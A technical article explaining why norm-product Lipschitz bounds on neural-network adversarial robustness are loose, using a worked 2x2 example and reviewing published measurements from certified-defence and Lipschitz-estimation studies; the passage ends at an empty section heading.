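# Why spectral-norm and Frobenius-norm bounds on adversarial robustness are loose, and what they can still tell a designer

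## What the norm bounds say and what attacks measure

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its output stable under small, worst-case changes to its input. The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a neural network misclassify it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

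One way to quantify this weakness is to attack the model and record the damage. The other is to calculate from its weights how far its output could move. The version of this calculation that needs the least computation multiplies together the spectral norms or Frobenius norms of the network's layers. The product is a valid upper limit but usually far too high. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than $10^{20}$. A loose bound may still be informative, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports one that closely tracks measured vulnerability across networks of varying compressibility.

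### Perturbations, budgets and the robustness gap

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a constant vector (the bias) and, except in the last layer, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation) to each coordinate. The most common activation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

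An adversarial perturbation is the change $a$ to the input $x$ that does the most damage within a size limit $\delta$, called the attack budget. Two norms are commonly used to measure size. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of $a$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once as long as no pixel changes by more than $\delta$. Barsbey and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the networks they trained on attacked images.

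One small matrix is enough to illustrate everything that follows:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $W$ can first be treated as a complete classifier with two inputs, two classes and no hidden layer, so that the scores are $Wx$. At the input $x=(0,1)$ the scores are 2 and −2, so class 1 wins by a margin of 4. In general, the margin of class 1 over class 2 is $w\cdot x$, where $w=(-1,4)$ is the first row of $W$ minus the second. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\delta=0.5$ lowers the margin most by moving each coordinate 0.5 against the sign of its weight. This perturbation, $a=(0.5,-0.5)$, lowers the margin by 2.5, to 1.5. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best perturbation is in the direction of $-w$ and lowers the margin by $0.5\sqrt{17}\approx 2.06$.

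Nothing here is an estimate. For a linear classifier the worst-case drop in margin is exactly

$$\max_{\|a\|_p\le\delta}\,|w\cdot a|=\delta\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

and $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, which is $1+4=5$ in the example. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, start from the ℓ∞ case of this formula before they turn to networks with a hidden layer, where the equality breaks down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew a general lesson from it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If the weights have a typical magnitude $m$ and there are $d$ inputs, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves the score by about $\delta m d$. The budget per pixel stays the same while the effect grows with the number of pixels, so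 even a linear model has adversarial examples once its input has enough dimensions.

Accuracy and margins are not what training minimizes. Training minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The robustness gap is the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation minus the average loss on clean inputs. In the notation of Barsbey and colleagues, lightly simplified,

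$$\Delta_p^{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|a\|_p\le\delta}\ell\big(f(x+a),y\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the loss. (One can define the same gap with the error rate in place of the loss.) With the usual log-loss, the toy classifier has a loss of 0.018 at $x=(0,1)$ and of 0.201 under the ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.5. Its gap at that input is 0.183.

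### Lipschitz constants and matrix norms

For a network with hidden layers there is no formula like the one with the dual norm, and the standard substitute is the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. This is the global constant. A local Lipschitz constant obeys the same inequality but only for inputs in some neighbourhood, for instance within distance $\delta$ of one image. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use an equivalent description: $L$ is the largest value, over all inputs, of the spectral norm of the network's matrix of partial derivatives.

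The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The example matrix maps $(1,-2)$ to $(-3,6)$, which is three times as long, and $(2,1)$ to $(4,2)$, which is twice as long. These are the largest and smallest stretch factors over all directions, so the singular values are 3 and 2 and the spectral norm is 3. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, here $\sqrt{1+4+4+4}=\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The ratio between the two norms is larger when more of the singular values are large, and it reaches $\sqrt r$ when all $r$ singular values are equal.

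Suppose a ReLU follows the matrix, so that the layer computes $\max(0,Wx)$ in each coordinate. Near $x=(1,0)$ both coordinates of $Wx$ are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the layer can stretch a small perturbation by a factor of 3. Near $(0,1)$ the second coordinate is negative, so only the first row of the matrix affects the output, and the local constant is the length of that row, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Near $(-1,0)$ both coordinates are negative, so the output is constant and the local constant is 0. The global constant is the largest local constant over all inputs, which is 3.

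### The norm-product bound in five steps

The bound on the robustness gap comes from five successive inequalities. Suppose the network has $d$ inputs and $K$ layers with weight matrices $W^1,\dots,W^K$, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of $\delta$.

1. Convert the budget to the ℓ2 norm. If no coordinate of $a$ exceeds $\delta$, then $\|a\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\delta$, with equality only when every coordinate moves by the full amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the factor is 28. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget the factor is 1 and this step drops out.

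2. Bound each layer by its norm. A layer that receives two different inputs $u$ and $u'$ adds the same bias to both, the biases cancel, and the outputs differ by $W(u-u')$. The length of that difference is at most $\|W\|_2\,\|u-u'\|_2$. One may replace $\|W\|_2$ with the larger $\|W\|_F$, which is easier to compute and which the common training penalty known as weight decay already pushes down.

3. Multiply across layers, and treat each activation as a map that never stretches. Replacing negative numbers with zero cannot move two numbers further apart, so the ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the stretching factors multiply:
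$$\|f(x+a)-f(x)\|_2\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_2\;\|a\|_2.$$

4. Take the worst case over all inputs. The first three steps hold for any $x$ whatever, so the product is an upper bound on the global constant $L$. The robustness gap depends only on what happens within $\delta$ of the inputs in the data, where the local constant may be much smaller. The bound uses the same number everywhere.

5. Pass from scores to loss. The log-loss also has a Lipschitz constant, at most $\sqrt2$ with respect to the ℓ2 norm of the scores, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues note in *Parseval Networks* (2017). A change in the scores can therefore raise the loss by at most $\sqrt2$ times its length.

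Together the steps give

$$\Delta_\infty^{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;\sqrt2\;\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_2\;\cdot\sqrt d\,\delta\;\le\;\sqrt2\;\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W^k\|_F\;\cdot\sqrt d\,\delta .$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from step 1, the product from steps 2, 3 and 4, and $\sqrt2$ from step 5. Barsbey and colleagues treat two classes with a single output score, where the loss constant is 1 and the norm of the last weight vector is a factor in the product. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the margin directly for a network with one hidden layer, and stop before step 5. For an ℓ∞ attacker, one can also skip step 1 and measure every layer in ℓ∞. A layer's norm is then its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 4 for the example matrix.

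Activations other than the ReLU can contribute their own constants to the product in step 3, and Kuang and colleagues write the product in this more general form. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, with a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the exact value is 1/4. A product that uses 1 is still valid, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times larger than necessary.

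Scaman and Virmaux credit the first upper bound of this sort to Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper also named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a bound for each layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that had made deep networks popular a year earlier. The bounds for its eight weight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. None of these is large, but their product is about 793,000.

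Applying the five steps to the toy classifier shows where a bound can become loose even with one layer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, step 1 gives $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Multiplying by the spectral norm gives 2.12, and multiplying that by the loss constant gives 3.0. Using the Frobenius norm instead gives 3.61. The true gap at $x=(0,1)$ is 0.183, so the slack factor, the bound divided by the quantity it bounds, is about 16. Very little of this slack comes from the matrix. The bound on the drop in margin is also 3.0 and the true drop is 2.5, a slack factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of nearly 14 enters at step 5, because the log-loss is almost flat when the classifier is confident and the constant $\sqrt2$ is set by where the loss is steepest.

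Using $L$ itself instead of the product would be better, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, which means no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from ℓ2 to every p-norm. With three layers, even approximating $L$ within any constant factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

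### From a bound on L to a guarantee

Steps 1 to 4 are enough for a statement about predictions, which is often what a user wants. Suppose that the network classifies $x$ with a certain margin. A perturbation $a$ moves the whole vector of scores by at most $L\|a\|_2$. To change the prediction, it has to lower the winning score, raise some rival score, or both, by a total of at least the margin. The most efficient way to spend a fixed Euclidean length on two coordinates is to split it equally, and two equal parts of a vector of length 1 sum to $\sqrt2$. So the margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|a\|_2$, and no perturbation smaller than

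$$R=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The distance $R$ is a certified radius. Once $L$ is in hand it costs a single run of the network, since the margin is there in the output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the version for other norms, in which $2^{1/q}$ replaces $\sqrt2$.

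Replacing $L$ with a larger number makes the certified radius $R$ smaller but keeps the guarantee valid. A designer can therefore trust a certificate based on the norm product without knowing how loose the product is. A popular way to estimate $L$ is to sample many inputs and take the steepest slope found, but that number can be too small, and then $R$ can exceed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

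The toy classifier has a margin of 4 at $x=(0,1)$. The dual norm gives the exact distance at which its prediction flips, and the certified distances are smaller, as follows.

| Budget norm | Exact distance | Certified with the spectral norm | Certified with the Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ℓ∞ (by way of step 1) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

These are respectable for a network with one layer and two inputs, but not at the scale of AlexNet. A margin of 10, divided by $\sqrt2$ times 793,000, gives a radius of about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step on the usual 256-level scale is a perturbation of length 0.004. The certificate is correct, but it does not cover any change that could occur in a stored image. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, while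 a large one does not show that any exist.

A certified radius also does not show whether the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at $x$ gets a certificate for staying wrong nearby. The usual summary figure, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\delta$.

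### Attacks from below, norms from above

An attack approaches the same quantity from the other side. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the clean input, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that researchers run together so that results from different papers are comparable. Whatever perturbation such a search ends on is one the attacker could really use, so the loss it causes is at most the true worst-case loss. The search may also miss a worse perturbation. Hence

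$$\text{gap under attack}\;\le\;\text{true gap}\;\le\;\text{norm bound}.$$

Nobody can measure the middle term for a network of practical size. What papers report as the looseness of a bound is nearly always the ratio of the two outer terms, and that ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{\text{norm bound}}{\text{gap under attack}}=\frac{\text{norm bound}}{\text{true gap}}\times\frac{\text{true gap}}{\text{gap under attack}}.$$

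The gap between a norm bound and an attack's result has two parts, the slack factor of the bound and the weakness of the attack. A badly set up attack can make the bound look worse than it is, and this happens easily. Raghunathan and colleagues saw PGD perform poorly when it followed the hinge loss, a common loss function, and switched to another loss for all their measurements, including those on networks they had trained with the hinge loss.

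The ordering is reversed for distances. Tsuzuku and colleagues order four of them, each at least as large as the one before: the radius from the norm bound, the radius from the true global $L$, the radius from the local constant, and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The perturbation an attack finds comes fifth, since it is at least as large as the smallest one. The gap between the first and second radii is the slack from steps 2 and 3, and the gap between the second and third is the slack from step 4.

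Raghunathan and colleagues report both an attack result and an upper bound on error for the same network, though their bound comes from a tighter method than multiplying norms. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST to keep this bound small. Its error on clean test images was 4.2%. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 the error rose to 16%, and they proved that no attack within that budget could push it above 35%. The empirical robust accuracy was therefore 84% and the certified robust accuracy 65%. The robustness gap in error rate is between about 12 and 31 percentage points, and the measurements do not show how much of that range comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack.

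## How large the gap between bound and measurement is

Raghunathan and colleagues left a wide range for the worst-case error of their MNIST network, and Kuang and colleagues cite norm products that are far too large. Both findings describe how loose a bound is, but they compare different quantities, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which quantities an author picks. Four comparisons are common:

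- a bound on the robustness gap in the loss, against the gap that an attack causes;
- an upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant $L$, against a lower estimate;
- certified robust accuracy, against empirical robust accuracy;
- the certified radius at an input, against the distance an attack needs to change the prediction there.

### Four comparisons on one classifier

The toy classifier $Wx$ from the previous section is small enough that we can compute all four values exactly. At the input $(0,1)$, where the margin is 4, the spectral norm gives the following.

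| Quantity | From the spectral norm | Exact value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness gap in the loss, ℓ∞ budget 0.5 | at most 3.0 | 0.183 | 16 times |
| Lipschitz constant | at most 3 | 3 | none |
| Robust accuracy on this input, ℓ∞ budget 0.7 | at least 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| ℓ∞ distance to a change of prediction | at least 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.2 times |

Every row uses the same classifier and bound, yet someone could cite the second row to call the bound excellent or the third to call it useless.

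The slack factor for the loss, the ratio of the bound to the measured increase, also depends on the budget $\delta$. The bound is proportional to $\delta$, while the loss of a confident classifier rises slowly at first and then faster. The ratio is about 67 for very small budgets and falls to 7 at a budget of 0.8, where the prediction flips. A slack factor for the loss therefore means little without the budget. Barsbey and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they test a bound on compressed networks (covered in a later section).

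Accuracy behaves differently because each input counts as either 0 or 1. If the perturbation budget lies between an input's certified distance and its exact one, certified accuracy at that input is 0 and true accuracy is 1. At any other budget, the two agree. Certified accuracy also cannot fall below 0%, so it doesn't show how loose a very loose bound is. A norm product that is a hundred times too large and one that is $10^{40}$ times too large may both certify 0% of a test set.

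The comparison of distances turns out to be closely related to the comparison of estimates of $L$. Suppose an attack changes the prediction at ℓ2 distance $D$ from an input with margin $m$. By the same reasoning that gives the certified radius, $L$ is then at least $m/(\sqrt2 D)$, so every successful attack supplies a lower estimate of $L$. If $\hat L$ is the norm product, the certified radius is $R=m/(\sqrt2\hat L)$, and dividing gives

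$$\frac{D}{R}=\frac{\hat L}{m/(\sqrt2\,D)}\;\ge\;\frac{\hat L}{L}.$$

At every input, the attack distance is at least the certified radius multiplied by the slack factor of the norm product. It can be much larger, because most inputs are not where the network is steepest. For the toy classifier with an ℓ2 attacker, the attack distance is 1.03 times the certified radius, and the slack factor is 1.

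### Norm bounds beside PGD on MNIST

The experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues date from 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks had one hidden layer of 500 units and the task was MNIST. They are still unusually complete. The authors trained five networks of the same shape with different objectives, calculated three upper bounds on the error of each, and attacked each one with PGD. The five objectives were:

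- NT-NN: the log-loss alone, with no regularization.
- Fro-NN: the hinge loss plus a penalty of 0.08 times the sum of the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer's weights and the ℓ2 norm of the output weights.
- Spe-NN: the same with the spectral norm of the hidden layer and a factor of 0.09.
- AT-NN: the log-loss on clean images plus, at half weight, the log-loss on images that PGD had altered with a budget of 0.3. This is a form of adversarial training.
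- SDP-NN: the hinge loss plus a penalty on the authors' own certificate.

All settings, including the choice of loss, were tuned using the error under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so the test of the two norm penalties against that attack was fair.

The spectral bound is the norm product written for a margin. If $W$ holds the hidden layer's weights and $V_i$ the output weights of class $i$, an attacker can raise the score of class $i$ relative to class $j$ by at most

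$$\delta\sqrt d\;\|W\|_2\,\|V_i-V_j\|_2 .$$

The Frobenius bound replaces $\|W\|_2$ with $\|W\|_F$. For MNIST at $\delta=0.1$, the factor $\delta\sqrt d$ is 2.8, so an image with a margin of 10 gets a certificate only if the product of the two norms is below about 3.6 for every rival class.

The paper's own certificate instead uses the gradient of the margin. The margin cannot change by more than $\delta$ times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient anywhere within the budget, which is the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers applied along the path from the clean image to the altered one. The gradient depends on the input only through the slope of each hidden unit's activation, which lies between 0 and 1. The certificate lets each slope vary independently over this range and bounds the worst combination. Finding that combination exactly is as hard as a well-known intractable graph problem,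 so the paper relaxes it to a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. The relaxation can only raise the result, so the bound stays valid. The program does not depend on the image, so it needs to be solved only once per pair of classes. With ten classes, this took about eight hours per network.

The semidefinite bound was lower than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but its distance from the error under PGD varied a lot. On Fro-NN the two were fairly close only because Fro-NN did badly under attack. On AT-NN, PGD caused an error of only 11%, and the semidefinite bound was far above that. Only SDP-NN had both a low error under PGD and a bound not far above it.

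The two norm-regularized networks, Fro-NN and Spe-NN, had higher error under PGD than SDP-NN's proved upper bound of 35%, which holds for any attack. This is strong evidence that the penalties did not work here, because a better attack could only have raised the error of Fro-NN and Spe-NN.

Raghunathan and colleagues also compared their certificate with one that Kolter and Wong obtained from linear programs (LP). LP-NN has the same shape as SDP-NN, but Kolter and Wong trained it to keep the LP bound small. All figures are error rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

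| Network | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-NN | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP-NN | 22% | 93% | 26% |

(The 15% for SDP-NN is the 16% quoted earlier. The paper gives one number in its table and the other in its text.)

For SDP-NN, certified and empirical robust accuracy differ by 20 percentage points with the semidefinite bound and by 84 with the LP bound. For LP-NN, they differ by 4 points with the LP bound and by 71 with the semidefinite bound. The two networks are about equally robust in practice, and neither bound is better in general. The gap therefore depends on both the network and the bound, and above all on whether the network was trained against that bound. Both bounds were close to useless on networks that had not been trained against them, even when those networks resisted attacks well.

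In one case, Carlini and colleagues found the true worst case by using formal verification, an exact but very slow search, on a network with 72 hidden units and ten images. The network misclassified four of the ten images without any attack and six at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, so its robustness gap in error rate was exactly 20 points on those images. Ten images are too few to say much about the network, but the small sample gives a fair idea of how much computation exact answers took at the time.

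### Upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects About Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared upper and lower estimates of $L$ and did not consider attacks on the loss. Their upper estimate is the norm product. For a residual block, which adds its input to its output, the factor in that product is the block's constant before the addition, plus 1. Their lower estimate is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) at any training example. This cannot exceed $L$, which is the largest such norm over all inputs.

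They first checked both estimates on a problem small enough to sample densely. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping clusters in a 10-by-10 square and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. The steepest slope at a training point was 135.8. The steepest slope among a million points spread over the whole square was 144.2, and sampling a square twice as wide gave the same number. The norm product was 389.1.

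So the product was 2.7 times too large in this network, while the estimate from 45 training points was only 6% too small. Khromov and Singh explain that the estimate is close because the output changes fastest near the boundary between classes. That boundary runs close to training points, so at least one of them usually lies in or near a region where the output changes quickly.

Khromov and Singh trained three copies of ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 weight layers, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They calculated Jacobian norms on 200,000 of the training images, and the norm product exceeded the resulting lower estimate by roughly 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already about $10^{27}$ before training. No single layer has to be extreme to produce numbers this large. An average factor of 3.5 per layer gives $10^{27}$ after 50 layers,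 and an average overestimate of about 6.3 times per layer gives $10^{40}$.

The gap also kept widening late in training. From epoch 60 onwards, the product grew roughly as the 7.3th power of the number of epochs, and the lower estimate grew roughly as the square root. Over the last 30 of the 90 epochs, the product therefore increased about twentyfold and the lower estimate about 20%.

A ratio between an upper and a lower estimate is ambiguous in the same way as a ratio between a bound and an attack. The product may be far too large, or the training images may miss a region where the network is very steep. Khromov and Singh tried several ways to find such a region.

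Using ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. This shifted the distribution of Jacobian norms upwards by less than a factor of 2. They also ran PGD for 1,000 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on six small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calculating Jacobian norms at the attacked images instead of the clean ones changed the lower estimate by at most 6%, and lowered it in three of the six networks. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs also made little difference.

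In the same PGD runs, the largest change in output that PGD caused, divided by the length of the perturbation, was between 79% and 83% of the lower estimate in all six networks. PGD reached this level even though it tries to increase the loss rather than the change in output. The lower estimate therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of the sensitivity an attacker can use, at least at that budget.

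None of this proves that $L$ itself is small. A million points cover the two-dimensional square in the toy problem well, but no sample covers the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet input. Khromov and Singh call the quantity they check an effective Lipschitz constant, meaning the steepest slope on and around the data. Their measurements would be compatible with a slope of $10^{20}$ in some region far from any photograph. This hardly matters for robustness on real images, because the attacker has to start from a real image and stay within the budget. However, a large part of the 40 orders of magnitude may come from the difference between a global constant and a local one, as well as from multiplying norms.

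The lower estimate also takes a lot of compute, which partly explains why researchers report the product so often. Computing it on all of ImageNet requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and takes almost as much compute as training the network. For ResNet18, a sample of 200,000 images gave a value about 10% too low and a sample of 50,000 gave one about 21% too low, but these errors are negligible next to a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

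### How the gap changes with depth and width

ResNet50 differs from the two-dimensional toy in nearly every way, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. To vary depth separately, Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D, a simplified digit dataset with 40 input values per example. From two hidden layers upwards, the product grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.3 and the lower estimate as the depth to the power 2.0. Their ratio therefore grew roughly as the depth to the power 1.3, making it about 3.3 times larger at five hidden layers than at two.

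With so few depths, a power law is hard to tell from an exponential, so one should not extrapolate this trend to 50 layers. Part of the growth in the product is real, since deeper trained networks were also steeper at the training points. At initialization, the lower estimate fell steeply with depth while the product rose slightly, so their ratio grew about 13-fold between two and five layers. Random layers apparently do not pass a perturbation on in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

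Width has a less regular effect. When Khromov and Singh widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the product, the lower estimate and the test loss all rose until the network had about as many parameters as there were training images, and then fell. On CIFAR-10, the lower estimate rose from 148 at the smallest width to 756 near that threshold, then fell to 106 at eight times the smallest width. A network with more weights can therefore be less sensitive than one with fewer. In fully connected networks on MNIST1D, however, the product seems to rise again at the largest widths.

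The effect of training on the gap also depends on width. At 256 hidden units, training raised the lower estimate 63-fold and the product 66-fold, so the ratio of the product to the lower estimate hardly changed. At 65,536 units, training raised the lower estimate 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to about a quarter of its initial value. The evidence is therefore less consistent for width than for depth.

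### Measurements since 2024

Much of the recent work compares one upper bound with another, which is not one of the four comparisons above. If a tighter method proves that $L$ is at most half the norm product, the product overestimates $L$ by at least a factor of two. The factor could be a thousand, because the tighter bound may also be loose.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, compared the norm product with their own tighter upper bound on randomly generated fully connected networks of up to 100 layers. At 60 units per layer, the product was 1.2 times the tighter bound with two layers, 1.5 times with 30, 1.8 times with 75 and 2.0 times with 100. The gap grows with depth here too, but very slowly. In Khromov and Singh's untrained networks, the ratio of the product to measured slopes grew faster than this within five layers. The tighter bound therefore probably shares most of the product's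 slack, and the product is probably more than twice too large for a random network of 100 layers.

The same caution applies to results on trained networks:

- Kuang and colleagues (2026) obtained a norm product of 26.78 for a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 on MNIST, and 17.88 with *ECLipsE*. The product is therefore at least 1.5 times too large.
- Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compared five fast upper bounds with one another on three-layer MNIST networks. The best was 17.3 at width 100 and 18.9 at width 400, against 18.8 and 19.9 for the earlier method that they set out to improve. The range is narrow and hardly depends on width, but all five are bounds from above, and their agreement does not place $L$ near 17.

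*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compares a certified upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant in a ball around one input with the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches that norm. A good bound should do this for a ReLU network, because almost every input has a ball around it in which no unit switches on or off, and the network is exactly linear there. The result shows that a valid bound can be nearly tight in a small enough neighbourhood, but not that it stays tight at the budgets attackers use, where many units may switch. It also covers only fully connected networks, not the architectures in wide use.

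For networks such as ResNet18, the published numbers are often upper bounds with no measurement beside them. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a product of layer norms of about $10^{50}$ for ResNet18. The largest Jacobian norm Khromov and Singh measured on a ResNet18 was about 280. These figures differ by about 47 orders of magnitude, but that is not a reliable estimate of the gap, because the weights come from different training runs and the two works may treat normalization layers differently. These layers rescale a network's internal values to a standard size, and how one counts them can change the product by many orders of magnitude.

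A huge bound is not always loose. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) gives weights for which the true constant grows exponentially with depth even though every layer is normalized. The construction starts with layers of width two, in which two nearby inputs move apart exponentially. To extend this to any larger width, the proof adds identity blocks to the weight matrices. Normalization acts on each column separately and the added columns already have length 1, so the two inputs separate exactly as before. The weights are chosen for the proof, and the result does not imply that training would find them. Still, the size of a norm product is not enough to show that it is loose without a lower estimate such as Khromov and Singh's.

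Standard transformers don't have even a norm-product bound. An attention layer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh could therefore report only lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant for a vision transformer on ImageNet. A global upper bound requires restricting the inputs or changing the attention layer, and it may still be enormous. One transformer with a finite bound, discussed in the section on training for tightness, has a bound of $10^{264}$.

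## Slack from changing norms and from multiplying layers

Steps 1 to 3 of the chain are easiest to check on a network without activations, because its sensitivity can be computed exactly. Such a network multiplies its input by a single matrix, $W^K\cdots W^1$. The spectral norm of this matrix is the network's Lipschitz constant, and it is the same at every input. If the norm bound is higher, the excess comes from changing norms or from multiplying layers.

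### Converting an ℓ∞ budget to ℓ2

Step 1 multiplies an ℓ∞ budget by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Because an ℓ∞ attacker can reach this length, the conversion is slack only to the extent that the network is insensitive to perturbations that move every coordinate equally far.

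For a single score $w\cdot x$, the exact worst case is $\delta\|w\|_1$ and the conversion gives $\delta\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, so the slack factor is

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}.$$

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ on $d$ inputs, bounding the effect of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation through the $\ell_2$ norm overestimates it by a factor of $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2/\|w\|_1$. This factor is 1 when all the weights have the same magnitude. If $k$ weights share one magnitude and the rest are zero, it is $\sqrt{d/k}$. An MNIST classifier would therefore lose a factor of 10 only if its sensitivity were concentrated in about 8 of the 784 pixels. Independent Gaussian weights give about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ for any large $d$.

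With several outputs, the exact quantity is the largest ℓ2 change in the output that an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation can cause. Finding it requires the operator norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, which is NP-hard to compute, whereas the norms from ℓ2 to ℓ2 and from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞ are easy (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*).

The slack still has an upper limit, which depends on the unit vector $v$ that the matrix stretches most, its top right singular vector. The attacker can move each coordinate by $\delta$, with the sign of the matching entry of $v$. This perturbation has a component of length $\delta\|v\|_1$ along $v$, so the output moves by at least $\delta\|v\|_1\|W\|_2$, and the slack factor of the conversion is at most $\sqrt d/\|v\|_1$. The factor is 1 when the entries of $v$ all have the same size, and at most about 1.25 when they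 look like Gaussian draws. For the toy matrix, $v=(1,-2)/\sqrt5$ and the upper limit is 1.05. With a budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation, $(0.5,-0.5)$, moves the output by 2.06. The conversion gives 2.12, so the actual slack factor is 1.03.

Measuring every layer in ℓ∞ avoids the conversion, but it usually gives a looser bound in deep networks. For example, a square layer of width 1,000 whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/1,000 has a spectral norm of about 2 and a largest row sum of absolute values of about 27. With one such layer, the row sum gives the tighter bound on how far any output coordinate can move, $27\delta$ against $2\sqrt{1000}\,\delta\approx63\delta$ from the spectral norm. With two layers, the row-sum bound is $740\delta$ and the spectral bound is $126\delta$. With ten, they are about $2\times10^{14}\,\delta$ and $32{,}000\,\delta$. The conversion multiplies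 the spectral bound by $\sqrt d$ only once, while the row sum is over 13 times the spectral norm at every layer.

### The Frobenius norm in place of the spectral norm

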